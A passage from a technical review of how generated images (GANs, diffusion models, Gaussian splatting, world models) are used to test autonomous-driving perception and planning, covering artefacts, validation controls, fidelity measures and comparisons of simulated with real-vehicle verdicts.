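The search runs for 100 rounds of 12 positions each. It needs no human labels because the mask serves as the correct answer, but this works only if the generated image shows what the mask contains. If Pix2PixHD leaves out the only car and DeepLabV3 correctly labels no car pixels, the score is 0. No real weakness could produce a lower score, so the algorithm keeps that position and tries similar ones.

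In the earlier example, keeping only the failures raises the share of invalid images from 5% to 61%. If half of the variants of an invalid image are also invalid, and 5% of the variants of a valid one are, about a third of the next round would be invalid before any further selection. Real weaknesses multiply in the same way, because finding a position where the network misses a visible car leads the search to similar positions. The number of failures the search finds therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the model fails on the road, even if every image is valid.

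Attaoui and colleagues knew about this problem and added a rule to discard generated images that don't match their masks. DeepLabV3 was trained on real photographs, so it usually scores higher on the generated image than on the simulator's image of the same scene. If it scores more than 0.1 lower on the generated image, the program discards that image. The researchers chose this limit by sorting 1,000 random pairs by score difference and looking for where the images stopped matching. They acknowledge that the filter may not be fully effective.

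This rule can discard real failures, for example when a dark car is easy to see in the simulator's picture but hard to see against realistic tarmac. It also keeps images in which DeepLabV3 misses the car in both versions. At least a quarter of the images the search kept scored 0, and such an image passes the rule only if the simulator's picture scored 0.1 or less. Some of these may be difficult views. Others may show cars so far away that DeepLabV3 misses them in the simulator's picture and Pix2PixHD leaves them out. Attaoui and colleagues report that distant cars tend to disappear in translation because the GAN's training images contained no cars that small.

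However, at least 5% of the real Cityscapes validation photographs also scored 0, so a score of 0 does not prove that a failure is an artefact. Training on the generated images raised DeepLabV3's median score on real photographs from 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.84 after extra training on the original photographs alone. Many of the generated images must therefore resemble real streets in useful ways, but they can improve training even if some of the failures on them are artefacts.

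Attaoui and colleagues found much clearer artefacts when they ran TACTIC, an older tool that uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs and searches for the version on which the network does worst. They applied five conditions to 220 Cityscapes photographs. The median score was 0.8 to 0.9 for sunshine, night and snow at night, but only 0.1 for rain and daytime snow, where the generated images contained no visible cars. A tester who read only the scores would conclude that the network can hardly detect a car in the rain. The paper's overall results for TACTIC appear to leave out most of these images, since only 5% of the scores included are below 0.69.

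### Searching without a correct answer

Many simulators cannot supply a mask at all. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, give the example of space simulators that draw the surface of Mars but do not label the rocks. Their method, ORBIT, uses CycleGAN to turn the simulator's picture directly into a realistic one. In place of the correct answer, the search uses one of four signs that a network's output may be wrong:

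- **Mirroring:** the program runs the network on the image and on its mirror image, and turns one of the results back. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong.
- **Noise:** the program adds faint random noise to the image and checks whether the result changes.
- **Surprise:** the program measures how far the network's internal activity on the image is from its activity on the training images.
- **Uncertainty:** the program runs the network five times with different neurons switched off at random, and measures how much the results vary.

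To compare these signs, the researchers took masks from a Mars simulator and used Pix2PixHD to generate images from them. They then scored the network on the images each search found. A lower score means the search found harder images.

| What guided the search | Median overlap with the correct mask |
|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.44 |
| Noise | 0.48 |
| Surprise | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | 0.63 |
| The correct mask | 0.50 |
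| Nothing (random images) | 0.64 |

Images selected by mirroring were at least as hard as those selected with the correct mask, while selecting by uncertainty was hardly better than choosing at random. The mirror check is a metamorphic test that compares the network's labels for an image and its mirror image. It should be less sensitive to missing objects, because a rock that the GAN leaves out is missing from both versions, so the network can label them alike and the test records no failure. But an odd texture could still make the two results disagree, and a network that misses a visible rock in both versions passes. The researchers first trained their network on some mirrored images, because the check works only if the network can handle them.

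A rock missing from the generated image still wastes search effort. Attaoui and Pastore warn that the search may turn the rover towards a small rock that the GAN then fails to draw. They consider this less likely with Pix2PixHD, which generates images from the mask, than with CycleGAN, which generates them from the simulator's picture.

### Four controls

These search tools reduce the number of artefacts but do not show which remaining failures are real. A tester can use four controls to find out.

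| Control | Result that points to the generator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test on real images of the target condition | The model does well on similar real scenes | The real scenes may not be similar enough |
| Translate the image there and back | The model also fails on the returned image | A missing object can reappear on the way back |
| Retest with a second generator | The failure disappears | Both generators may make the same mistake |
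| Inspect failures by hand | The object is missing or unrecognisable | It takes time, so samples are small |

### Real night images at Volkswagen

Testing on real images is the most direct control, but the comparison must be fair. Xu, Souly and Brahma tried this in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems* (2021), using data from Volkswagen's innovation centre in California. They labelled cars, motorbikes and large vehicles, such as trucks and buses, in 3,959 images from about eight hours of motorway driving. They trained the detector YOLOv5 on 3,511 of the daytime images and no night images.

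They then tested it on 149 real night images and on 149 day images that CycleGAN had turned into night. The table gives the average precision for each class, and the last row is the average over the three classes.

| Class | Objects, real night | Objects, generated night | Score, real night | Score, generated night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,055 | 996 | 0.189 | 0.392 |
| Big vehicles | 227 | 180 | 0.132 | 0.051 |
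| Motorbikes | 12 | 21 | 0.294 | 0.119 |
| All | 2,294 | 1,197 | 0.205 | 0.188 |

The detector did twice as well on generated cars as on real ones, and less than half as well on the other two classes. The averages in the last row are similar only because these differences cancel out when each class counts equally. Weighting the classes by their number of objects gives about 0.18 for real night and 0.34 for generated night, so whether the generated images seem to predict real night performance well depends on the choice of average. The motorbike scores mean little because they are based on only 12 and 21 motorbikes.

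The two sets also show different scenes, with about 14 cars in each real night image and about 7 in each translated day image. In heavier traffic, more cars are far away or partly hidden behind others, which lowers a detector's score at any time of day. The car scores could differ for that reason, or because CycleGAN's night images are too bright and the cars in them are easy to see. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in scenes, but their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

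A fairer test would match the day and night images by number and size of vehicles before translating the day images. Testing the detector on unaltered day images with light and heavy traffic would show how much crowding alone lowers the score.

Xu and colleagues found one type of error in both the real and the generated sets. In one night image from each, the detector missed a truck but reported its lower half as cars, probably because the recording car's headlights lit only that part. This suggests that a generated image can reveal a genuine weakness in the detector. But these are two chosen examples, and a count of such errors in both sets would be stronger evidence.

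The researchers could not conclude from their results whether a tester could validate a detector with GAN images alone. The images were more clearly useful for training. Adding 3,511 generated night images to the training set raised the detector's score on real night images from 0.205 to 0.445. With only 150 added images, the score was 0.343 when they were generated and 0.379 when they were real.

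### Translating there and back

Suppose a detector finds a car in a day image but misses it in the generated night version. The tester can translate the night image back into day and run the detector again. If the detector still misses the car, darkness did not cause this second miss, because the returned image is bright, and one of the two translations has probably damaged the image of the car. The tester then has to look at the night image to see which one.

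If the detector finds the car again in the returned image, the night image may still be faulty, because CycleGAN could have restored a missing car from faint patterns like those Chu and colleagues found. Adding a little noise to the night image before translating it back would destroy such patterns, but it could also spoil the returned image enough to make the control useless.

Xu and colleagues made 3,511 of these there-and-back images, though they used them for training. If every night image in the training set comes from a GAN and every day image is real, a detector could learn to associate the GAN's typical flaws with night. Using GAN images for both prevents this. A detector trained only on there-and-back day images and generated night images scored 0.660 on real day images, compared with 0.643 for one trained on real day images and the same generated night images. To train a detector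 this well, the there-and-back images must have kept most vehicles recognisable, although the night images in between could still have lost some.

### Retesting with a second generator

A failure caused by one generator's error should usually disappear when another generator translates the same scene. Suppose a second generator translates the scenes behind the 490 failures in the first example, and that it also makes 5% of its images invalid, but in unrelated scenes. Suppose also that where the first failure exposed a real weakness, the model always fails again if the second image is valid. About 15 of the 300 artefact failures would recur, along with about 186 of the 190 real ones. Counting only the failures that recur would lower the artefact share from 61% to about 7%.

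However, two generators trained on the same images may make the same mistakes, such as leaving out distant cars. If the second generator also produces invalid images for half of the scenes that the first one spoils, about 93 artefact failures would recur and the artefact share would still be about 33%. The second generator should therefore differ from the first in both design and training data.

Attaoui and Pastore ran their searches with both Pix2PixHD and CycleGAN, then grouped the resulting scenes by the similarity of their simulator masks. Nearly every group contained scenes from both generators. With the uncertainty measure, for example, only 2 of 31 groups came from a single generator. The two searches therefore led to similar kinds of landscape, but because the grouping didn't use the generated images, it doesn't show whether the network would fail on both versions of the same landscape.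 To check that, a tester has to give both generators the same scenes and count the failures that occur with both.

### Inspecting failures by hand

The oldest control is to look at the images. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of test methods, notes that many studies print examples of their generated images and report how many of the images people judged valid. A few examples are weak evidence, because researchers tend to choose clear ones. It is better to inspect a random sample of the failures, along with some of the passes.

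In the first example, suppose people inspect 100 of the 490 failures and find that 61 are invalid. The artefact share is then 61%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 70% if the images are independent. Suppose they also inspect 100 of the 9,510 passes and find that 2 are invalid. The tester can now estimate the failure rate on valid images:

1. Invalid images among the failures: 0.61 × 490 ≈ 299.
2. Invalid images among the passes: 0.02 × 9,510 ≈ 190.
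3. Valid images in total: 10,000 − 299 − 190 = 9,511.
4. Failures on valid images: 490 − 299 = 191.
5. Failure rate on valid images: 191 / 9,511 ≈ 2.0%.

The model's output should stay hidden here too, because people who know that the detector missed a car may be quicker to blame the generator.

To save time, Attaoui and Pastore recommend sorting the failures into groups of similar images and inspecting about five from each. This gives a good overview of the kinds of failure, but five images are weak evidence about a whole group. If all five are valid, up to 45% of the group could still be invalid.

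Grouping also exposes repeated images. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a GAN that turned different source images into the same difficult test image, a common fault called mode collapse. A tester who counted each copy would report one failure as many.

### Whether the model uses the same evidence in both images

These controls start from failures, but a pass can also mislead. A steering predictor might give the same angle for a real photograph and its synthetic copy, but rely on lane markings in the photograph and an odd sky pattern in the copy. Its pass on the synthetic image would then be weak evidence of how it steers on a real road.

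*Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) introduced a measure for this, decisive-feature fidelity (DFF). It compares the parts of the two images that matter most to the model's output, instead of comparing all their pixels, all the model's internal features or only its final outputs. A follow-up study, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested the measure under stricter conditions. "Mechanism parity" means that a model relies on the same evidence in both images. The method has four steps:

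1. Take a real photograph and a synthetic image of the same scene from the same camera position.
2. For each image, let an optimisation program alter the pixels until the model's output shifts by a set amount, while keeping the changes as small and smooth as possible.
3. Record how much each pixel changed. Large changes mark the parts of the image that most affect the output.
4. Average each of these maps down to a grid of 16 × 16 cells and compare the two grids.

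In the second step, the program minimises

(output − target)² + w × average pixel change + λ × roughness of the altered image

where w and λ set how strongly it penalises large and uneven changes. The comparison in the last step is

DFF = (1/256) × Σ (Mᵣ − Mₛ)²

where Mᵣ and Mₛ are the values in the same cell for the real and the synthetic image. Despite the word "fidelity", a lower DFF means that the evidence is more similar. A second measure, C-DFF, first averages the map over each class of object, such as road, building or sky, and then compares the averages. It shows which parts of the scene the model relies on more or less in the synthetic image.

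The researchers used 96 KITTI photographs and their Virtual KITTI 2 copies. Ten generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene in the style of Virtual KITTI 2. All ten were diffusion models, so the results are not direct evidence about GANs. The three driving models were a steering predictor and two parts of the YOLOP network, one that marks the drivable road and one that marks lane lines. Running each driving model on all 960 generated images gave 2,880 comparisons with the real photographs.

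In 426 cases, or 14.8%, the synthetic image looked faithful but the model relied on different evidence. An image counted as faithful if it ranked high on a combination of its structural similarity to the Virtual KITTI 2 picture and the agreement between the model's outputs on the synthetic and real images.

If faithfulness and evidence were unrelated, ranking alone would put about 13.5% of the comparisons, or 389, in this group. The actual count of 426 is only about 37 higher, although the difference is statistically significant. The ranks are also relative to the other images in the test, so a highly ranked image can still have low output agreement. For lane lines, agreement averaged only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an example that the paper presents as faithful scored 0.20.

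Output agreement was a poor guide to whether these models used the same evidence. If it were a good guide, DFF would fall as agreement rose, giving a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.14 for drivable road and −0.09 for lane lines. For steering it was +0.22, the opposite sign. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, all three correlations were close to zero.

A weak correlation could also mean that DFF is mostly noise, so the researchers checked whether it detects a known difference. They trained one copy of the steering predictor to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another copy to keep using the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original predictor. The map for the first copy was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and that copy's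 DFF from the original predictor was about twice that of the second copy. This is good evidence that DFF can expose a steering predictor that gives the right angle for the wrong reason. The researchers could not build a similar test for the two YOLOP models.

The measure is less reliable for individual images. When the researchers made the maps with a different method, the two sets of DFF values correlated at 0.87 for drivable road but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. When they replaced all of the predictor's learned values with random ones, the new steering maps still correlated at 0.56 with the originals, so the maps partly reflect the image rather than what the model has learned. The 96 pairs come from only three recordings, so they are a narrow sample of roads.

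Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, had already applied the class-by-class measure to 2,126 pairs of KITTI photographs and Virtual KITTI 2 pictures, without using a generator. In the rendered pictures, the steering predictor relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. An engineer could use these differences to decide which parts of a simulator to improve.

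The steering results need caution. In a check on 50 rendered pictures, the predictor's output typically missed its target by 0.40, five times the researchers' 0.08 margin for success. The follow-up study with ten generators also found a different pattern: in its generated images, terrain lost weight along with poles, traffic lights and vegetation. A list made for one simulator or generator may therefore not apply to another.

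*Quantifying Fidelity* reported an improvement from training a generator to lower DFF, but in the follow-up study none of the generators trained this way did significantly better than the one trained without it. The researchers had changed both the training method and the test, so they could not tell which change caused the different result.

They limit their claims to single images from one camera, these three driving models and these ten generators. They write that a low DFF is not evidence that a system is safe, and that it does not measure planning or how a model behaves over time. They recommend using DFF to choose images for people to inspect. Checking all 2,880 cases takes about 50 minutes on a single graphics processor.

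## Using diffusion models, reconstructed scenes or edited photographs instead

Testers who distrust GAN images can change a scene's appearance with a diffusion model, paste a car into a real photograph, reconstruct a recorded street in 3D or generate a whole video. These methods differ mainly in which parts of the scene they generate rather than copy, and the generated parts still need checking.

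### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step, usually guided by a text prompt such as "a road at night". The text doesn't determine where the road goes, so the tester has to supply part of the scene.

In instruction editing, the model receives the source image and a command such as "change season to autumn". InstructPix2Pix, a common model of this kind, combines three noise predictions at each step:

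noise = e(nothing) + s₁ × [e(image) − e(nothing)] + s₂ × [e(image, text) − e(image)]

Here e is the noise the network predicts from the inputs in brackets. A higher s₁ keeps the result closer to the source image, and a higher s₂ makes the edit stronger. No setting guarantees that the road keeps its shape, because the network redraws every pixel.

Inpainting copies the pixels under a mask that covers, for example, the road, and repaints the rest, so the lane markings stay where they were. But the road also keeps its original lighting, and a parked car can disappear if the mask leaves it out.

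A tester can also condition the diffusion model on a map of the scene, using an added network such as ControlNet. A segmentation map specifies the class of each pixel, but usually not the colour of a traffic light. A depth map describes the shapes of cars and buildings, but not lane markings, which are flat. An edge map includes the outlines of the markings. All these maps guide the generated image but do not guarantee that it matches them. In the study of ten diffusion generators, even images that looked faithful could change which evidence a driving model used.

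### Diffusion images in closed-loop tests

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, changed the scenery in the Udacity driving simulator while the simulator continued to calculate the car's movement. They compared three strategies:

1. **Instruction editing:** InstructPix2Pix redraws the whole image, with s₁ set to 2 and s₂ to 10.
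2. **Inpainting:** Stable Diffusion repaints everything except the road, using an exact mask from the simulator.
3. **Inpainting with refinement:** ControlNet adds noise to the inpainted image and redraws it, guided by the edges of the original. This blends the road into its new surroundings but can also change its shape.

They used Lambertenghi and Stocco's segmentation score for the road class to reject images with an altered road, requiring a score of at least 0.9. They then showed people 108 pairs of original and altered images, half of which the validator had accepted, and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

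| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

The reported false-positive rate of 3% is 3 of all 87 pairs. A tester needs to know what share of the accepted images are faulty, which is 3 of 51, or about 6% (95% interval 2% to 16%). The validator also rejected a quarter of the images that people considered good. Neither figure includes the 21 pairs without agreement, which are probably the hardest.

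Diffusion models were too slow for long simulations, so Baresi and colleagues trained CycleGANs to imitate them, one for each strategy in each of nine conditions. The closed-loop method therefore still relies on GANs. CycleGAN also redraws the road, so inpainting no longer guarantees that the markings stay in place. The program also applied the road check to the CycleGAN images, but the survey covered only diffusion images, so the 6% figure may not apply to the CycleGAN ones.

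The researchers tested four lane-keeping models: DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer one based on a vision transformer. They grouped the conditions by how much the images differed from the training data. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes differed least, while dust storms, forests and night differed most. The table adds up the collisions and lane departures for all four models.

| Strategy | Images rejected | Failures, familiar conditions | Failures, intermediate | Failures, unfamiliar | Total |
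|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | About 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | Under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The 600 failures are about 20 times the 31 found in the simulator's own conditions. Part of that difference probably comes from the larger number of runs, since testing nine conditions with three strategies takes 27 runs per driving model. More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, which people rated the least realistic strategy. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have caused the models to make errors. The 189 failures from the other two strategies are more likely to reflect real weaknesses, but nobody has checked them on a road.

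Further training on a mixture of original and generated images reduced failures in the simulator's own conditions by 35% on average. This suggests that the models learned something useful from the generated images, although the extra training alone could explain part of the improvement.

The researchers left out snow and rain because these can change the correct steering. They also ran a preliminary test in the CARLA simulator with InterFuser, a planner that uses three cameras and lidar. For this test, the mask and validator also covered vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. InterFuser committed no infractions in the original scenery, but ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in the generated scenery. Segmentation misses changes in a light's colour, so someone would need to inspect the images from the 25 red-light failures to check that the lights still looked red. The lidar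 data also stayed the same, though a real dust storm could disturb lidar as well as cameras.

A run of 2,000 simulation steps took 15.7 minutes without altered images, 16 with CycleGAN, 53 with inpainting, 74 with refinement and 77 with instruction editing. Instruction editing was the fastest of the diffusion methods per image, at 0.9 seconds, but the program had to replace about half of its images. The CycleGAN time excludes training, which took more than 150 hours of GPU time for 36 CycleGANs, including those for CARLA. A CARLA run took 16.6 minutes without altered images, 19.9 with CycleGAN, and between 2.5 and 8 hours with the diffusion models.

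### Pasting cars into real photographs

*Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) describes a tool that changes one object in a photograph and keeps almost everything else, whereas inpainting keeps the road and replaces its surroundings. In software engineering, fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs. The tool cuts a car or pedestrian out of one Cityscapes photograph, pastes it at the same position in another, and makes the same change to the labels. It can also recolour a car. The correct output for each edited image is therefore known, and everything outside the edit is a real photograph.

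Before pasting, the tool makes three checks:

- The vanishing points of the two photographs, where parallel lines appear to meet, must lie in the same quarter of the image. This helps to keep the object at the right size.
- The lower left corner of the object's box must be on the road.
- The object's median brightness must be within about 2% of that of the area it covers.

Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 images and ran five segmentation networks on them. They counted an inconsistency when the share of correctly labelled pixels was at least one percentage point lower than on the original photograph. They found 1,210 inconsistencies, or about one in every 620 tests. Added cars caused 877, added people 280 and recoloured cars 53.

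A few faulty images can easily account for failures this rare. The three authors inspected every image with a drop of at least five points and a tenth of those with smaller drops. They counted an image as a false positive if any one of them thought it could not occur in the real world. The table shows the share of false positives by size of drop.

| Network | 1 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | 10 points or more |
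|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | No failures |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | No failures |

For four of the five networks, moderate drops were more trustworthy than larger ones. A tester who looks only at the largest drops will therefore see many faulty images. The last column is uncertain because only 20 drops reached ten points. These percentages are shares of the failures, while the diffusion validator's 3% is a share of all judged pairs, so they are not comparable.

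The faulty images included cars that were too small for their surroundings, cars pasted over pedestrians, sunny reflections on cloudy streets and missing shadows. Woodlief and colleagues tried to filter them out with a classifier trained on more than 48,000 original and edited images. The classifier learned to recognise edited images but could not separate good edits from bad ones.

Adding an object took about 0.6 seconds and recolouring a car 0.1 seconds. Labelling a new Cityscapes photograph by hand took more than 90 minutes on average, while checking a suspicious edit takes a few seconds, so it is practical to inspect every reported failure. However, the method tests single images, and mislabelling a bus does not necessarily make a car drive badly.

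### Rebuilding a recorded street

A closed-loop test needs new views whenever the car leaves the recorded path. Gaussian splatting supplies them by representing the street as a large number of small, blurred ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw an image, the software blends them from front to back:

pixel colour = Σ cᵢ αᵢ × Π (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of ellipsoid i, αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, and the product covers every ellipsoid j in front of ellipsoid i. An optimisation program adjusts the ellipsoids until the drawn images match the recording. *REAP* (2026) notes that the method can render new views in real time.

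Close to the recorded path, the geometry is usually good because the program has matched real photographs taken from nearly the same positions. But a front camera moving straight ahead sees most surfaces from a narrow range of directions, which leaves their distance uncertain. An ellipsoid at the wrong distance can look right from the path and wrong from beside it. If the camera moves sideways by b, the object appears in the wrong place by

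error ≈ f × b × |1/z′ − 1/z|

where f is the focal length in pixels, z is the true distance and z′ the reconstructed one. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car that is 25 m away but reconstructed at 20 m is off by 2 pixels when the camera moves 0.2 m, and by 20 pixels when it moves 2 m. The recording also contains no information about surfaces that no camera saw, such as the far side of a parked van.

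*GA-Drive* (2026) describes the typical flaws in such views as blur, missing pixels, neighbouring pixels that blend together, and gaps where depth changes sharply. *GeoV2V* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate views shifted sideways from the path. When the researchers withheld the original video from the model, depth errors distorted the vehicles, yet PSNR at a 2 m shift fell only from 23.9 to 23.3 decibels. A tester relying on that score would have missed the distortion. Shifted views are also hard to check against photographs because real datasets lack simultaneous recordings from parallel paths.

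This weakness can bias a closed-loop test. A planner receives worse images the further it drifts from the human driver's recorded path, and these could turn a small mistake into a crash that would not occur on the road. Reporting how far the car was from the recorded path when it failed would help identify such crashes.

### Repairing the images with a video model

Some tools use a video diffusion model to repair flaws in a reconstruction, but the repair can change the scene. *LangDriveCTRL* (He, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2025) edits a reconstructed drive following plain-language instructions, then refines the result with a video model. Stronger refinement generally makes the video look more realistic but risks losing details of the reconstruction.

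The video model can change an inserted vehicle's shape, colour or type, or remove parts of it. In one example, refinement made an inserted taxi look realistic but removed its roof light. He et al. use a vision-language model to review the video and adjust the settings. Its first correction restored the light but left the taxi too bright, and its second kept the light and corrected the brightness. For a driving test, the tester would need to repeat the lane and object checks after refinement, even if the reconstruction had already passed them.

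### Generating the whole drive

A world model generates future images from earlier ones and the car's actions. It can show places and events that no vehicle has recorded. Waymo (2026) introduced one based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It produces both camera images and lidar data, and its examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. According to Waymo, the model's output stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one, while the output of Gaussian splatting does not.

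A world model that isn't anchored to a recording or map has no fixed road to preserve. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) therefore uses Gaussian-splatting renderings to anchor the parts of the scene that the cameras recorded, and generates the rest. Its FID for six-camera nuScenes videos still worsened with length, from 19.6 at 21 frames to 58.9 at 211 frames.

*FrozenDrive* (2026) checks its generated scenes more directly, by measuring how much the generated lanes overlap the true ones. It also compares objects and backgrounds across frames. Its scenes were slightly less consistent over time than those of MagicDrive-V2, a generator built on a video model. A lane check on single images can miss such inconsistencies, because a car may change shape between frames that each look correct.

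### Separating realism from agreement

None of these image measurements shows whether a driving model behaves the same way in generated and real scenes. Companies sometimes claim such agreement without publishing the evidence. In December 2025, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that, according to early studies of Wayve's GAIA-3 world model, simulated tests closely match real driving, but it gave no figures. Waymo's announcement includes realistic videos but does not compare driving results.

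Several academic tests come close to measuring agreement between simulated and real-world results but don't measure it directly. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) tests the realism of traffic by running NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 planner in 288 difficult NAVSIM scenes and checking whether the other cars brake and keep their distance as cars do in the recordings. *WorldLens* (2025) scores planners inside generated videos on a scale from 0 to 1 by multiplying route completion by PDMS. One example it presents as good scores only 0.103. Without the same drive in the real world for comparison, a tester cannot tell whether the planner or the video caused the low score.

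Waabi, a self-driving truck company, argues for comparing each real scenario with its simulated copy, instead of comparing overall statistics. Suppose a truck brakes hard in 10 of 100 real scenarios, and in the simulated copies of a different 10. The rate of hard braking is the same, but the simulator is wrong about 20 of the 100 scenarios.

*DecoupleGS* (2026) runs the UniAD planner on real images and on Gaussian-splatting versions of the same scenes. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 m on the real images and 0.82 m on the DecoupleGS images. On images from three other simulators, HUGSIM, OASim and RealEngine, it was between 0.94 and 1.15 m. However, blank images raised the error of VAD, a similar planner, by only 0.09 m when it still received the car's speed. The 0.06 m difference for DecoupleGS is therefore weak evidence that UniAD processed the two sets of images similarly, unless the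 tester also shows that its path depends on the images.

A method from NVIDIA uses paired results to reduce the number of real drives a tester needs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, measure the same drives on the road and in simulation, and use these pairs to correct a larger set of simulated results:

estimate = mean real result + β × (mean of extra simulated results − mean of paired simulated results)

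The number β depends on how closely the two kinds of result are related. With n paired drives, k extra simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

Luo and colleagues used simulator results to help predict real driving performance and got a less uncertain estimate than the real drives alone gave. With 100 real drives paired with simulations and 10,000 extra simulations, a correlation of 0.9 between real and simulated results would reduce the margin of error to about 44% of its original size, while a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to 87%. The paired drives correct consistent simulator errors, so the simulator does not have to be accurate. But both sets must represent the same kind of driving, so 100 sunny drives cannot correct 10,000 simulated snowstorms. Luo and colleagues limit the method to average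 results and say that rare, severe failures need separate tests.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports one of the few published comparisons between a world model and real vehicles. Xiaomi ranked six versions of its driving model by dangerous lane changes and by late braking, and reports that the rankings in the world model matched those on the road. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one scale rises with better driving and the other with worse. With only six versions, the 95% intervals for the strength of the correlation are roughly 0.24 to 0.99 and 0.09 to 0.98. The result supports using the world model to compare versions of Xiaomi's system, but it doesn't show that the failure rates match or that individual failures would recur.

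Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality combined measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor images, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models in safety-critical uses.

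### Choosing a method

The times for GAN and diffusion images in this table are from the Udacity experiments, and the times for photographs are from the Cityscapes experiments. The rendering speeds are from *DecoupleGS*.

| Method | Preserved by construction | Typical errors | Check it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN translation | Nothing, though the layout often survives | Missing or invented objects | Compare each object with the source | About 0.01 s per image, plus training for each condition |
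| Instruction editing | Nothing | Altered roads, unrealistic scenery | Check the road and objects in every image | 0.9 s per image, with about half rejected |
| Inpainting | Pixels under the mask | Lost objects outside the mask, mismatched lighting | Confirm that the mask covers everything relevant | 1.2 s per image, plus an accurate mask |
| Conditioning on a map | Nothing exactly, but the map guides the layout | Changes to details that the map omits | Check markings, signs and light colours | 2.2 s per image for inpainting with edge-guided refinement |
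| Edited photograph | Everything outside the edit | Wrong size or lighting, overlaps, missing shadows | Inspect every reported failure | 0.1 to 0.6 s per image, plus inspection |
| Gaussian splatting | No exact guarantee, but geometry is usually good near the recorded path | Blur, gaps and distorted vehicles away from the path | Compare model outputs on real and rendered images, and record the distance from the path | A reconstruction for each scene, then 32 to 45 images per second |
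| World model | Nothing, unless a recording or map anchors it | Changing objects, drifting lanes, unrealistic reactions | Compare the same driving model in paired real and generated drives | Expensive training, though some models run in real time |

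## Comparing test verdicts with a physical vehicle

The most direct check of external validity is to run the same scenarios in the test and on a physical vehicle and count how often the verdicts agree. Vehicle time is expensive, so testers can usually repeat only a few scenarios, and the conclusions they can draw from the counts depend heavily on how they chose those scenarios.

### The agreement table

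Suppose a tester picks 100 simulated scenarios at random and repeats each one on the vehicle.

| | Vehicle fails | Vehicle passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fails | 12 | 8 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Test passes | 6 (false confidence) | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The verdicts agree in 86% of scenarios, but two other shares are more useful:

share of test failures that reproduce = 12 / 20 = 60%

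share of real failures that the test missed = 6 / 18 ≈ 33%

Overall agreement is a poor measure because the vehicle passes most scenarios. A test that passed every scenario would agree with the vehicle 82% of the time but miss every failure. Because the counts are small, the two shares have wide 95% intervals of 39% to 78% and 16% to 56%.

Testers have good reason to spend their track time on simulated failures, but this can hide false confidence. Suppose 40 of 2,000 simulated scenarios fail. The tester repeats all 40 on the vehicle, along with 60 of the 1,960 passes chosen at random. The vehicle fails in 24 of the 40 and in 3 of the 60. Among the repeated scenarios, the simulated test missed 3 of 27 real failures, or 11%. But the 60 passes were sampled from 1,960, so the test probably missed about 3/60 × 1,960 = 98 failures across all the scenarios, or 80% of the estimated 122 (24 + 98).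 A tester who repeats only the simulated failures cannot estimate this share.

The same counts give an estimate of the real failure rate:

real failure rate = 0.02 × 24/40 + 0.98 × 3/60 ≈ 6.1%

The simulated rate was 2%. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* gives an example of formal reasoning about how simulated and real outcomes align, and describes it as a first step towards defensible safety claims from simulation.

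### A full-size car on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated test verdicts with those from a full-size Lincoln MKZ. The car ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. In each scenario, it turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions with different timings. In about 2% of them, the run was unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian.

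They chose seven versions to repeat with a pedestrian dummy on a Californian test track, and ran each one two to five times.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation (2 versions) | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe in simulation (5 versions) | 1 run | 14 runs |

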